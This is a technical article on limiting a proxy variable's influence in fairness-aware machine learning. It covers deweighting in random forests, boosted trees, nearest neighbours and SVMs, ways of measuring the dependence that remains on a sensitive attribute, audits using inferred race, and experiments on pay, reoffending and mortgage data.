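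Categorical variables cause a milder version of the same problem. dsld turns the six occupations into five columns and gives each column the full weight the user chose for occupation. By default, it also sets the number of columns considered per node from the size of the original table, which gives two for the pay data. If the other variables fill four columns, a weight of 0.2 on occupation leaves a 40% chance that a node considers at least one occupation column. If occupation were a single column, the chance would be 11%. However, a split on one of the five columns does less than a split on a single occupation column could, because it can only separate one job from all the others. ranger can keep a category in one column by ordering its values by their average outcome, and its manual recommends this. An analyst who switches between the two formats needs to choose the weight again.

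### Reducing the gain instead

The other way to deweight a variable in a tree is to keep it as a candidate at every node but multiply the gain of its splits by a factor below 1. The algorithm then splits on the variable only if the reduced gain is still the largest. Neither this method nor EDF's version needs data on S, unlike Fair Forests, which uses S to choose splits.

In the simplified pay data, a factor of 0.2 on occupation reduces its gain from 361 to 72. This is still larger than age's gain of 25, so the first split still uses occupation. It switches to age only when the factor falls below 25/361, or about 0.07. At any one node, lowering the factor therefore has no effect until it crosses a threshold, at which point the node splits on a different feature. The thresholds differ between nodes, which smooths the effect across a whole forest, but an analyst can't work them out without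 fitting the model.

The effect of deweighting depends on the tree's depth. With a factor of 0.05, a tree limited to one split uses only age. A tree with two levels of splits also starts with age, but age then explains nothing more within each group, so the tree splits on occupation next, despite its heavily reduced gain. It ends with the same four groups and predictions as a tree without deweighting.

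The major packages differ in which of the two approaches they offer, and their setting names are confusing. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used libraries for boosted trees.

Like EDF, XGBoost can change the probability that a variable enters a random subset, using its feature_weights setting. But XGBoost considers every variable at every node by default, so the weights do nothing until the user turns on variable sampling. XGBoost's *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling* does this by sampling two of ten variables at each node. A reply in the forum thread *Feature_weights does not work as expected* said "No not at all" when a user asked whether the weights work like the penalty factors in glmnet.

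CatBoost also has a setting called feature_weights, but it reduces gains. CatBoost's *Common parameters* says the setting multiplies the score of each candidate split and is available only when training on a CPU, not a GPU. LightGBM's gain factor is named feature_contri. It can also be set as feature_penalty, although a larger value gives the feature more influence.

The regularization.factor setting in ranger also multiplies gains, but only for variables that the forest has not used yet, to keep the number of variables small. Once any tree has split on a proxy, the factor no longer applies to that proxy in later splits. This makes it a poor choice for deweighting, since a proxy strong enough to worry about is likely to be used early. Wright's source code for the package, *R/ranger.R*, turns off parallel processing when this setting is on, because the trees have to share a list of the variables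 already used.

| Setting | What it changes | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ranger, split.select.weights | Chance of being considered | Every node |
| XGBoost, feature_weights | Chance of being considered | Only with sampling of variables turned on |
| LightGBM, feature_contri | Gain | Every split |
| CatBoost, feature_weights | Gain | Every split |
| ranger, regularization.factor | Gain | Until the forest first uses the variable |

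The same factor can have different effects in different libraries, even in CatBoost and LightGBM, which both reduce gains at every split. By default, CatBoost scores a split by how closely the new tree's values align with the errors it is trying to correct. Under the formula in CatBoost's *Score functions*, the score for the first split in the simplified pay data is proportional to the wage gap, not its square. Age therefore replaces occupation in the first split once occupation's factor falls below 5/19, or about 0.26. With LightGBM's squared-error gain, the threshold is 0.07. A factor of 0.2 would remove occupation from the first split in CatBoost but not in LightGBM.

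### Boosting can restore what deweighting removed

A random forest grows its trees independently and averages their predictions. Boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. It multiplies each tree's contribution by a learning rate, so each tree corrects only part of the remaining error. The trees are usually shallow. By default, XGBoost uses a learning rate of 0.3 and limits each tree to six levels.

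Shallow trees ought to make EDF's weights more effective, since there are fewer nodes per tree at which a proxy can enter. But if one boosted tree fails to use the proxy, the proxy's effect stays in the errors, and every later tree has another chance to pick it up. Suppose that each tree has one split and considers three of ten variables, the proxy has a weight of 0.1, and it gives the best split whenever the algorithm considers it. If it is also unrelated to the other variables, the expected share of its effect that the model has recovered after T trees is

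1 − (1 − 0.3p)ᵀ

where p = 0.037 is the chance that a tree considers it. After 100 trees the share is 67%, and after 500 it is over 99%. In a random forest of one-split trees, the share would be about 4% however many trees there were. Even a weight of 0.01 lets a boosted model recover 11% of the effect after 100 trees and 43% after 500.

Gain factors have the same weakness. In the simplified pay data, with one-split trees, a learning rate of 0.3 and a factor of 0.05 on occupation, the factor reduces occupation's gain to 18, so the first tree splits on age, which has a gain of 25. That tree removes 30% of the age gap, leaving $3,500 and a gain of about 12, so the second tree splits on occupation. With a factor of 0.01, the first split on occupation comes in the fourth tree. In real data, a small enough factor can keep a proxy out for much longer, because chance patterns always give the other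 variables some gain. Still, the factor mostly delays the proxy's entry and does little to limit its effect afterward.

In a boosted model, the number of trees affects how much deweighting limits the proxy's influence. Analysts commonly choose that number by adding trees until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. If the proxy is useful for prediction, they will tend to keep adding trees while the model recovers the proxy's effect.

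### Neither approach caps the effect

Each setting affects which variable the algorithm splits on, but not how much the predictions differ between the two sides of the split. In CatBoost, for example, the feature weight affects the score of a split, but the values in the resulting groups are still ordinary averages of the errors. A deweighted proxy that the tree still splits on can therefore move the prediction as far as any other variable. LightGBM and XGBoost can cap each tree's output with the max_delta_step setting, but the cap applies equally to every variable.

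In a forest, EDF's weights are easier to reason about than gain factors, because their effect on the draws follows from a formula and changes gradually, and averaging over 500 trees removes most of the randomness. Gain factors depend on how useful a variable is, so they mainly remove splits where another variable would have done almost as well. This should reduce accuracy only slightly, but it leaves the proxy's influence in place where it is strongest.

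A forest does allow a strict limit if the analyst sets the weights by tree. ranger accepts a separate list of weights for each one. An analyst could give the variables in C a weight of 1 in 125 of the 500 trees and a weight of 0 in the other 375. Since a regression forest averages its trees,

forest prediction = 0.25 × full forest + 0.75 × reduced forest

This is the same mixture that EDF produces in a linear regression with one proxy. Changing a person's occupation while holding everything else fixed moves the prediction exactly a quarter as far as in the full forest. This holds for any tree depth and any number of variables in C. For boosted trees, the analyst can train the full and reduced models separately and average their predictions.

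## How is influence limited in nearest neighbours and support vector machines?

The k-nearest-neighbours method (k-NN) predicts an engineer's income by finding the k most similar engineers in the training data and averaging their incomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, the predicted probability is the share of neighbours with a yes. k-NN has no coefficients to shrink or splits to make rarer. A variable affects the prediction only by helping to determine which engineers count as similar, so Matloff and Zhang limit its influence at that step.

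### Measuring similarity on a common scale

The usual measure of similarity is straight-line distance. The squared distance between two people is the sum of their squared differences on each variable, so the units matter. If two people differ by ten years in age, age adds 100 to their squared distance, while a difference in occupation, coded as columns of zeros and ones, adds at most 2. Measuring age in months would raise its contribution to 14,400. Analysts therefore usually standardise the variables first, so that each has a standard deviation of 1.

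EDF then multiplies each column in C by a weight w between 0 and 1. Every difference on that variable shrinks by the factor w, so its part of the squared distance shrinks by w²:

squared distance = Σ wᵢ²(difference on variable i)²

Variables outside C have a weight of 1. A weight of 0.5 leaves 25% of the proxy's contribution, 0.2 leaves 4%, and 0.1 leaves 1%. A weight of 0 gives the reduced model.

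"Weight" can be ambiguous here. A comment in *R/Quick.R*, part of the source code for Matloff's qeML package, describes 0.2 as the variable's weight "in the distance function", but the code multiplies the column by 0.2. In software that applies weights to the squared differences, the equivalent weight would be 0.04 (0.2 squared).

When each category has its own zero-one column, standardising stretches the columns for rare categories more than those for common ones. If a share p of engineers have a certain job, the squared gap between them and everyone else on that job's standardised column is 1/(p(1 − p)). This is about 41 for a job held by 2.5% of engineers and 4.5 for one held by 34%. With a weight of 0.2, holders of the rare job are still 1.3 standard deviations away from other people on that column, while holders of the common job are only 0.4 away. Multiplying all the zero-one columns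 by the same factor, instead of standardising each separately, avoids this difference.

### Why predictions can jump

Suppose there are two equally common jobs, so that a standardised column puts them 2 standard deviations apart. The training data contain Anna and Ben. Anna has the same job as a new engineer, differs in age by 1 standard deviation and earns $70,000. Ben has the other job, differs in age by only 0.2 and earns $50,000. Anna's squared distance is always 1, while Ben's is 0.04 + 4w²:

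| Weight on occupation | Anna's squared distance | Ben's squared distance | Prediction with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.04 | $70,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.04 | $70,000 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.68 | $50,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | $50,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | $50,000 |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change the prediction. At about 0.49, Ben becomes the nearest neighbour and the prediction falls by $20,000 at once. With 25 neighbours, one swap moves the average by only $800, but the prediction still depends entirely on who is among the 25. *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters* (2025) describes a common variant that weights each neighbour's outcome by the reciprocal of their distance. With this weighting, swaps at the edge of the group change the prediction less.

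In a large dataset, lowering a variable's weight can have no effect until the weight is very small. Suppose the data contain the same two jobs and two other variables, which are normally distributed and independent of each other and of the job. An engineer who is average on both variables has many colleagues in the same job who are almost identical. Nobody from the other job can be among this engineer's 25 nearest neighbours until the weighted gap between the jobs is smaller than the distance to the 25th nearest colleague. This happens when the weight w falls below roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of people in the training data. The threshold is 0.036 when n is 19,090 and 0.16 when n is 1,000. Below the threshold, the remaining effect of the job falls with the square of the weight, so halving the weight from 0.036 to 0.018 removes three quarters of the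 effect.

The threshold is higher for people with unusual characteristics, and for everyone when there are more variables outside C, because their neighbours are further away. A weight of 0.2 can therefore change one person's prediction a lot and leave another's unchanged. As with forests, averaging the predictions of the full and reduced models limits influence more evenly.

### What the published code does

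The dsld package passes nearest-neighbour jobs to qeML, which uses another of Matloff's packages, regtools. The variables are standardised first, then the columns in C are multiplied, and then the neighbours are found. R Documentation's *k-NN Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, the manual page for regtools, explains that standardising creates a "level playing field" before the user scales some variables up or down. In its example, which is about accuracy rather than fairness, giving age a weight of 0.5 and weeks worked a weight of 1.5 reduces the mean absolute error in predicting engineers' incomes from $25,342 to $25,197.

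A user who calls regtools directly gets a different scale. According to the manual, regtools standardises the variables, but the source code in *R/KNN.R* uses a function that maps each one to the range from 0 to 1. Matloff describes this function in *Miscellaneous Utilities* as better behaved when standard deviations are very small. The same weight then has a different effect. If the standard deviation of age is a sixth of its range, a change between the two equally common jobs counts as much as 6 standard deviations of age, compared with 2 after standardising. The weight on occupation would have to be a third as large to have the same effect relative to age.

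To save time on later predictions, regtools averages the outcomes around each person in the training data when it fits the model, and stores the results. By default, a new person gets the stored average of their nearest training point. This makes jumps in the prediction more likely, since a small change in the weight can replace all 25 contributors at once. The user can reduce this problem by averaging the stored values of several nearby points.

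The code also appears to have a bug. For new people, *R/Quick.R* multiplies the columns in C by the weight w, and then the prediction function in *R/KNN.R* multiplies them again. The training data are multiplied only once. The search therefore shrinks a new person's proxy value towards the average by a factor of w, compares it with the unshrunk values of people in the training data, and applies the weight to the difference.

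For occupation, the extra multiplication can match people to the wrong job. About 22% of the engineers in the pay data work in occupation 101. In the standardised column for that occupation, they have a value of 1.88 and everyone else has −0.53. A weight of 0.3 moves a new engineer in occupation 101 from 1.88 to 0.56, which is closer to −0.53 than to 1.88. The nearest people are then those in occupation 141, the best-paid occupation, because it is the omitted category and has no column. With a weight of 0.5, the new value is 0.94 and the search still favours the correct job.

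The double multiplication may have affected the later fairness test by Mittal and colleagues, who applied the dsld function to the pay data. Lower weights on occupation cut the correlation between predicted income and gender by almost half, but the mean error jumped by about $3,100 between weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The bug would produce a jump in that range. If they used a version with the bug, their results are weak evidence about weighted distance itself. An analyst can avoid the problem by standardising and multiplying the columns by hand, then giving them to nearest-neighbour software with its own scaling and weighting turned off.

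### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine (SVM) classifies people by a score, f = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and predicts yes when the score is positive. Code yes as y = 1 and no as y = −1. The usual version chooses the coefficients to minimise

½ Σ bᵢ² + K Σ max(0, 1 − yf)

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the people in the training data. A person adds nothing to the second sum if their score has the correct sign and is at least 1 in size. Otherwise they add more the further their score falls short. The region where scores lie between −1 and 1 is called the margin, and smaller coefficients make it wider. K sets the price of errors relative to a wide margin. (Most software calls it C, but here C is the deweighted set.)

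In 2022 Matloff and Zhang proposed limiting the sum of squared coefficients for the variables in C. They did not test it experimentally, and they repeated the proposal in their 2023 talk. The dsld package has deweighting functions for linear and logistic regression, forests and nearest neighbours, but none for SVMs. An SVM also produces scores instead of probabilities, so measuring its fairness with ρ² requires an extra step to convert them.

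The proposal is easy to carry out with ordinary software. As in linear regression, a penalty can replace the limit. Give each variable in C an extra penalty δᵢ, with δᵢ = 0 for the others, so that the first part becomes

½ Σ (1 + δᵢ)bᵢ²

Now define new coefficients aᵢ = √(1 + δᵢ) bᵢ and new columns uᵢ = xᵢ/√(1 + δᵢ). The product aᵢuᵢ equals bᵢxᵢ, so every score stays the same, and the penalty becomes ½ Σ aᵢ². This is the ordinary SVM problem with the new columns. A separate penalty on a proxy is therefore the same as multiplying its column by

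w = 1/√(1 + δ)

before an ordinary fit. An extra penalty of 3 corresponds to a weight of 0.5, and 24 corresponds to 0.2.

For example, a dataset might contain two people, one with c = 1 and x = 1 who is labelled yes, and one with c = −1 and x = −1 who is labelled no. With K large enough, the ordinary SVM gives c and x a coefficient of 0.5 each. An extra penalty of 3 on c changes the coefficients to 0.2 on c and 0.8 on x. Halving the c column and fitting an ordinary SVM gives the same model, because the coefficients are then 0.4 and 0.8, and 0.4 on the halved column is equivalent to 0.2 on the original. For a new person with c = 1 and x = −0.5, the penalty changes the score from 0.25 to −0.2, which changes the prediction from yes to no.

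Here x takes over all the influence that c loses, just as other variables can in linear regression. Sample size also matters in the same way. With K fixed, a weight of 0.2 may greatly reduce a proxy's coefficient in a small dataset but barely change it in a large one.

### From coefficients to distances with a Gaussian kernel

Many SVMs use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two people are, so that the boundary between yes and no can curve. The Gaussian kernel is

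similarity = exp(−γ × squared distance)

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A new person's score is then a weighted sum of their similarities to people in the training data, with yes cases pushing it up and no cases pushing it down.

A support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel has no separate coefficient for each variable, so an analyst can't directly penalise the coefficients of the chosen variables. Multiplying those variables' columns by a weight still works, and the distance in the kernel becomes the same weighted distance as in k-NN. Suppose γ is 0.5 and two people differ by 2 standard deviations on the proxy but are otherwise identical. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity is 0.14 with a weight of 1, 0.61 with a weight of 0.5 and 0.92 with a weight of 0.2.

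Similarity changes smoothly with the weight, so an SVM's scores don't jump as k-NN predictions do, although the decision for a person near the boundary can still switch from yes to no. The weight doesn't cap the proxy's effect either. A lower weight increases the penalty for giving people with different proxy values sharply different scores, but the model may still do so if that prevents enough errors in the training data.

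### Why rescaling a column matters only for some methods

Multiplying a column by 0.2 deweights it in k-NN and in SVMs, but not in every method:

| Method | What happens when a column shrinks to a fifth | Do predictions change? |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Its coefficient becomes five times as large | No |
| Ridge regression | A coefficient five times as large would cost 25 times as much | Yes |
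| Decision tree | The cut-offs shrink to a fifth as well | No |
| k-NN | The column keeps 4% of its part of the squared distance | Yes |
| Linear SVM | A coefficient five times as large would cost 25 times as much | Yes |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | The column keeps 4% of its part of the squared distance | Yes |

Dividing a variable's values by five reduces its influence in k-NN and in SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, because k-NN has no coefficients that could offset the change and a Gaussian kernel has none for individual variables. Ridge regression and linear SVMs could offset it with a larger coefficient, but they penalise large coefficients, so the variable ends up with less influence. Least squares has no such penalty and can offset the change completely. Trees are also unaffected, because they use only the order of the values, which stays the same.

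This explains why dsld standardises the variables for nearest neighbours and for penalised regression but not for forests. It also means that any standardising has to happen before the analyst multiplies a column. Software that standardises afterwards returns the column to its original scale, which cancels the deweighting without warning. The svm() function in the popular R package e1071 standardises by default, so an analyst who uses it for EDF has to turn that off.

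## How is the remaining dependence on the sensitive attribute measured?

EDF reduces the dependence of predictions on S without promising to remove it, so an analyst needs to know how much is left. Matloff and Zhang measure it with ρ², the squared correlation between two quantities, T and W. T stands for the prediction and W for the sensitive attribute:

- If Y is a number, such as income, T is the prediction itself. If Y is yes or no, T is the predicted probability of a yes.
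- If S is a number, such as age, W is S itself. If S is a category, such as sex, W is the estimated probability that a person with those values of X belongs to the category, P(S = 1 | X).

ρ²(T, W) = Cov(T, W)² / (Var(T) × Var(W))

The result lies between 0 and 1. If S has several categories, as race does, each category gets its own ρ².

A single number suits juries and lets an analyst plot fairness against accuracy. Matloff and Zhang squared the correlation because the square is the share of the variance in one quantity that the other explains. They replaced categories with probabilities because they consider correlation better suited to continuous quantities than to columns of zeros and ones.

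For example, suppose a workforce has four equally common types of engineer, and a model predicts their incomes:

| Type | Predicted income | Share who are women (W) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 40% |
| B | $60,000 | 30% |
| C | $60,000 | 10% |
| D | $70,000 | 20% |

The covariance of T and W is −500, the variance of T is 50 million and the variance of W is 0.0125. So ρ² is 500² / (50,000,000 × 0.0125), or 0.40.

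### The probability of being a woman is not the same as being one

In this example, sex explains less than 3% of the variation in predicted income. The probability of being a woman, which varies much less than sex does, explains 40%. A juror who hears "0.40" may conclude that it is the share explained by sex itself.

The two figures are related by a simple formula. Everyone with the same X gets the same prediction, and W is the average of S among those people, so Cov(T, W) equals Cov(T, S). It follows that

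ρ²(T, W) = corr(T, S)² ÷ (Var(W)/Var(S))

The divisor is the share of the variation in S that the other variables explain, which here is 0.0125/0.1875, or 6.7%. The plain correlation between predicted income and being a woman is −0.16. Its square is 0.027, and dividing that by 0.067 gives 0.40.

Deweighting doesn't change the divisor, so ρ² is a reasonable way to compare different penalties on the same data. It is less reliable for comparing datasets, because ρ² can be close to 1 even when X contains almost no information about S, as long as the predictions follow the little information there is. A ρ² for age also isn't comparable with a ρ² for sex, since W is a person's actual age in the first case and a probability in the second.

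W also has to come from a second model that predicts S, and the quality of that model affects the score. Suppose this model doesn't distinguish type B from type C and gives both a 20% chance of being a woman. The income predictions don't change, but ρ² rises from 0.40 to 0.67. Random error in W lowers ρ² instead, so an analyst could make a model look fairer by predicting S badly. If the error has as much variance as W itself, ρ² falls by half.

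Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of choice matters in practice. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, scored 22 models on each of three datasets with a different measure that also needs a classifier for S. They then changed the classifier and checked whether the models kept the same order. Three similar versions of logistic regression gave almost identical rankings of how independent the predictions were of S. The rank correlation between ordinary logistic regression and a version using a Gaussian kernel was 0.84 on law school data, 0.11 on crime data and −0.49 on insurance data. Their classifiers predict S from the prediction alone, not from X, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ρ².

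The plain correlation with S avoids the second model entirely. Matloff and Zhang's worry about zeros and ones doesn't seem like a strong reason to reject it, because for a two-group S it has a clear meaning:

corr(T, S) = gap in average prediction × √(p(1 − p)) / standard deviation of T

where p is the share of people in the group. Its weakness is that small groups get small correlations. If the gap is one standard deviation of the predictions, the correlation is 0.5 for a group that makes up half the population, but only 0.14 for a group that makes up 2%.

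### The later software reports a different number

dsld has moved to the plain correlation, so its figures can't be set beside those from 2022. The 2024 source file *R/Performance.R* offered both. One option computed ρ², with W from a logistic regression. The default used S itself and, for yes-or-no outcomes, the decision at a cut-off of one half instead of the probability. The comments in the file describe the default as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, and so do Mittal and colleagues in their account of the package. But the last line of the code returns an ordinary squared correlation whichever option the user picks.

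By 2025, the function in *R/Utils.R* computed an ordinary, unsquared correlation by default, with a separate 0/1 column for each category of S. The manual for version 2.0.0, released in October 2026 (Matloff, Abdullah and colleagues, in *Data Science Looks at Discrimination*), describes signed correlations, which use the probability of a yes when the outcome is yes-or-no.

Converting one of these newer figures to the 2022 measure requires squaring it and dividing by the share of variation in S that X explains, which means fitting a model for S. Without the conversion, the four types of engineer would score −0.16 in dsld and 0.40 on the 2022 measure. Percentage improvements also differ, because a penalty that halves ρ² reduces the plain correlation by only 29%. An advantage of the newer figure is that its sign shows which group gets the lower predictions.

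### What to report alongside a correlation

Neither version of the correlation takes account of scale. Suppose the analyst moves every prediction in the example halfway towards the average of $60,000, and an employer selects everyone with a predicted income above $52,000:

| | Original predictions | Halfway to the average |
|---|---|---|
| ρ² | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with being a woman | −0.16 | −0.16 |
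| Gap in average prediction | $2,667 | $1,333 |
| Women selected | 60% | 100% |
| Men selected | 80% | 100% |

The gap in dollars halves and the difference in selection rates disappears, but both correlations stay the same. Deweighting the occupation-only pay model worked in the same way, so ρ² would show no improvement. Whether there is one depends on how the firm uses the predictions. If it uses them to set pay, the dollar gap is the relevant measure. If it only ranks people and takes the top tenth, moving everyone halfway to the average doesn't change who is selected, so ρ² should stay the same.

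An analyst should therefore report the gap between the groups' average predictions, in the units of Y. This gap is easy to understand, and calculating it doesn't require a second model.

Groups can also have the same average prediction when the predictions depend strongly on S. Suppose a model predicts $60,000 for every man, $40,000 for half of the women and $80,000 for the other half. The correlation between the predictions and sex is zero, but a lender who requires a prediction of at least $70,000 approves half of the women and none of the men. Matloff and Zhang acknowledge that zero correlation doesn't generally imply independence, and the package's introductory page, also called *Data Science Looks at Discrimination*, includes the same warning. If the predictions lead to decisions, the analyst should report the share of each group selected at the actual cut-off, and at a few others if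 the cut-off might change.

Selection rates, in turn, don't show who gets the wrong decision. Suppose 20 of 100 white defendants and 40 of 100 Black defendants go on to reoffend. A model produces the same spread of risk scores in both groups and flags 30 people in each, so ρ² is zero and the selection rates are equal. Suppose also that the 30 flagged white defendants include all 20 who reoffend and 10 who don't. The model then wrongly flags 12.5% of the white defendants who don't reoffend. If all 30 flagged Black defendants reoffend, the model wrongly flags no Black defendants but misses a quarter of those who reoffend. An analyst who cares about equalized odds needs both error rates for each group. For a numerical outcome such as income, the nearest equivalent is the average of prediction minus outcome in each group, which shows whether the model's predictions are too low on average for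 one of them.

Each of these figures needs a margin of error. In the guide to the original EDF package, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the average ρ² over 100 random splits has a standard error of 0.0027. The standard deviation across splits was therefore about 0.027, which is large enough to hide the effect of a modest penalty. Error rates for small groups are even less precise. If a group makes up 5% of 1,000 held-out people and a tenth of its members default, the rate of missed defaults is calculated from only five people.

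### Auditing still needs data on S

EDF can train without S, but all of these measures need S or some substitute for it. Skipping the measurement is risky because other variables can take over a deweighted proxy's influence. Matloff and Zhang assume that an analyst who has to leave S out of the prediction rule may still use it to test the results.

The analyst may need S only for a representative sample, such as customers who agree to state their race. They can fit the model for W on that sample and apply it to everyone else. As long as W is accurate for every combination of the variables that the prediction uses, Cov(T, W) equals Cov(T, S), so the analyst can use the probabilities W in place of the missing S to calculate the average gap.

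Firms without such a sample often infer race from names and addresses instead. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested how well this works on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. They matched each voter to the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. They also inferred each voter's race with a common method that combines census statistics on first names, surnames and neighbourhoods, and assigned the most probable group. Then they estimated how much more each group paid than white voters, once with self-reported race and once with inferred race:

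| Group | Self-reported race | Inferred race, mixing only | Inferred race, full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The full audit overstated the gap between Black and white voters by 29% and understated the gap for Asian voters by 14%. After controlling for age, sex, and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–white gap was still overstated, at $2.27 with inferred race compared with $1.74 with self-reported race.

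Two errors affect the measured gap in opposite directions. The first is mixing. About 22% of the people the method labelled Black were white, and about 11% of those it labelled white were Black. The middle column shows the effect of mixing alone, because every voter is given the average premium of their self-reported group. Mixing lowers the "Black" group's average to $2.08 above the true white average and raises the "white" group's to $0.37 above it, which leaves a gap of only $1.71.

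The second error arises because the method uses neighbourhood to guess race, so it tends to assign people to whichever group is unusually common in their ZIP code. Premiums also vary by ZIP code. Xin and colleagues found that the labelling errors were larger in ZIP codes whose racial make-up differed more from the state's, and that the errors were still correlated with unexplained differences in premiums after adjusting for this difference in make-up. For Black voters, the second error more than cancelled the effect of mixing.

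Overall accuracy is a poor measure of either problem. The method labelled 81% of voters correctly, but it labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

This is probably a hard case for inferred race, because the premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, so both the outcome and the guess about race depend heavily on address. An audit of a model that makes little use of location might do better. Using the probabilities instead of the most likely label would also remove the mixing error if the probabilities were accurate. It wouldn't remove the geographic one, since

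Cov(T, S) = Cov(T, W) + Cov(T, S − W)

and the last term is zero only if the errors in guessing race are unrelated to the predictions. A firm that infers race from addresses and also predicts from variables linked to address has little reason to expect that.

Xin and colleagues recommend using audits based on inferred race as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. They also note that a trusted third party could hold the data on race and run the audit instead, so that the insurer never sees anyone's race.

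## What did the experiments find?

Norman Matloff and his collaborators have published six tests of deweighting on three datasets. All three record S, so the researchers could measure the remaining dependence on S without guessing anyone's race or sex.

| Data and outcome | Method | C | S | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' pay | Linear regression | Occupation | Sex | 500 random splits |
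| Reoffending within two years | Random forest | Risk score, gender, prior offences, age | Race | 100 random splits |
| Boston mortgage denials | Random forest | Loan-to-value ratio | Race | Not stated |
| Boston mortgage denials | Nearest neighbours | Loan-to-value ratio | Race | Not stated |
| Engineers' pay | Nearest neighbours | Occupation | Sex and age | 5 folds |
| Engineers' pay | Nearest neighbours | Occupation | Sex | 10 folds |

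Matloff and Zhang ran the first four tests for their 2022 paper. Mittal and colleagues ran the last two for the 2025 revision of their paper on dsld. In the linear and forest tests, ρ² fell by roughly a third and accuracy hardly changed. The nearest-neighbour results are erratic, and faults in the software or set-up probably explain the worst of them.

### Engineers' pay with a linear model

The test on the pay data has the most repetitions and the simplest design. The averages for each penalty on occupation were:

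| Penalty | Mean absolute error | ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,631 | 0.22 |
| 4 | $25,586 | 0.22 |
| 25 | $25,548 | 0.22 |
| 625 | $25,524 | 0.21 |
| 5,625 | $25,576 | 0.18 |
| 15,625 | $25,671 | 0.15 |

The fall in ρ² from 0.22 to 0.15 is far too large to be due to chance, since the package guide by Matloff and Zhang implies a standard error of about 0.0012 for 500 splits. Most of the fall comes at the two largest penalties, as expected, because the smaller ones barely change the coefficients in a dataset of this size.

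The changes in error are harder to interpret. Matloff and Zhang see in this column a small initial gain in accuracy, which they had expected from ridge regression, then a slight loss. But penalties of 1, 4 and 25 all leave more than 99.8% of an uncorrelated variable's coefficient, so the models in the first three rows are practically the same. Their errors still differ by $83, which must be almost entirely noise.

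The apparent gain of $107 between penalties of 1 and 625 could easily be chance. In the package guide, the average over 100 splits for a penalty of 1 was $25,536, with a standard error of $109. The paper's estimate of the same quantity was $25,631, which is $95 higher, and the whole column spans only $147. With 500 splits, the standard error should be about $49 per row, or about $69 for the difference between two rows.

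The largest penalty probably does reduce accuracy, but only slightly. Its error is about $100, or 0.4%, above the average of the first four rows. It also cuts ρ² by a third, and this trade-off is the best evidence in favour of EDF.

The table has no row for a model without occupation, but its error can be roughly estimated. The added error should grow approximately with the square of the distance moved toward that model, and a penalty of 15,625 moves an uncorrelated variable almost halfway. Removing occupation might therefore add a few hundred dollars to an average prediction error of more than $25,000. If so, an analyst who wanted the largest reduction in dependence could delete the variable and lose at most about 2% of accuracy.

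### Reoffending with a random forest

The second dataset comes from the controversy over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, disputed the analysis. Matloff and Zhang predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, with race as S.

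To choose C, they used FOCI, an algorithm that selects variables for predicting a given outcome without assuming a particular kind of model. They asked it to predict whether a defendant was African-American. It ranked the COMPAS risk score first, followed by sex, the number of prior offences, age, the date when custody ended and the number of juvenile felonies. Matloff and Zhang put the first four in C and gave them all the same weight:

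| Weight | Misclassification rate | ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 0.314 |
| 0.8 | 21.1% | 0.303 |
| 0.6 | 21.2% | 0.303 |
| 0.4 | 21.2% | 0.287 |
| 0.2 | 21.3% | 0.277 |
| 0.1 | 21.9% | 0.249 |
| 0.05 | 21.3% | 0.248 |
| 0.01 | 22.0% | 0.221 |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.01 cut ρ² by 30% and raised the misclassification rate by half a percentage point. That rise is no bigger than the fluctuations between neighboring weights. For example, a weight of 0.1 gave a rate of 21.9%, while the weights on either side both gave 21.3%.

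Matloff and Zhang point to "something of a 'phase change'" in ρ² between weights of 0.2 and 0.1, but the evidence for it is thin. ρ² fell by 0.028 there and by almost as much between 0.05 and 0.01. Lowering a variable's weight in a random forest gradually reduces the chance that the variable is considered, so a threshold would be surprising. The table also gives no standard errors, so readers can't tell a threshold from chance.

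At a weight of 0.01, the forest hardly uses the four variables in C, so the last row is close to what deleting them would give. ρ² is still 0.22, so most of the original dependence remains, presumably because the other variables also carry information about race. Two of those, the custody date and the juvenile felonies, were on FOCI's own list. Matloff and Zhang suggest that a larger C might help.

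The low misclassification rate is also a reason for caution. Models of two-year reoffending in the COMPAS data usually misclassify about a third of defendants, but this forest misclassified only about a fifth. The custody date may be part of the reason, because if it can refer to a period in custody after the new offence, it partly reveals the outcome. No court would have that information when making a prediction. A forest with such a variable could lose the risk score, prior offences and age without becoming much less accurate. Deweighting might therefore reduce accuracy more in a model that used only information available at the time of prediction.

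### Mortgage denials with a random forest

The third dataset covers 2,380 mortgage applications in Boston in 1990, 2,041 from white applicants and 339 from Black applicants, according to a guide on GitHub. Matloff and Zhang predicted whether the lender denied each application, with S indicating whether the applicant was Black.

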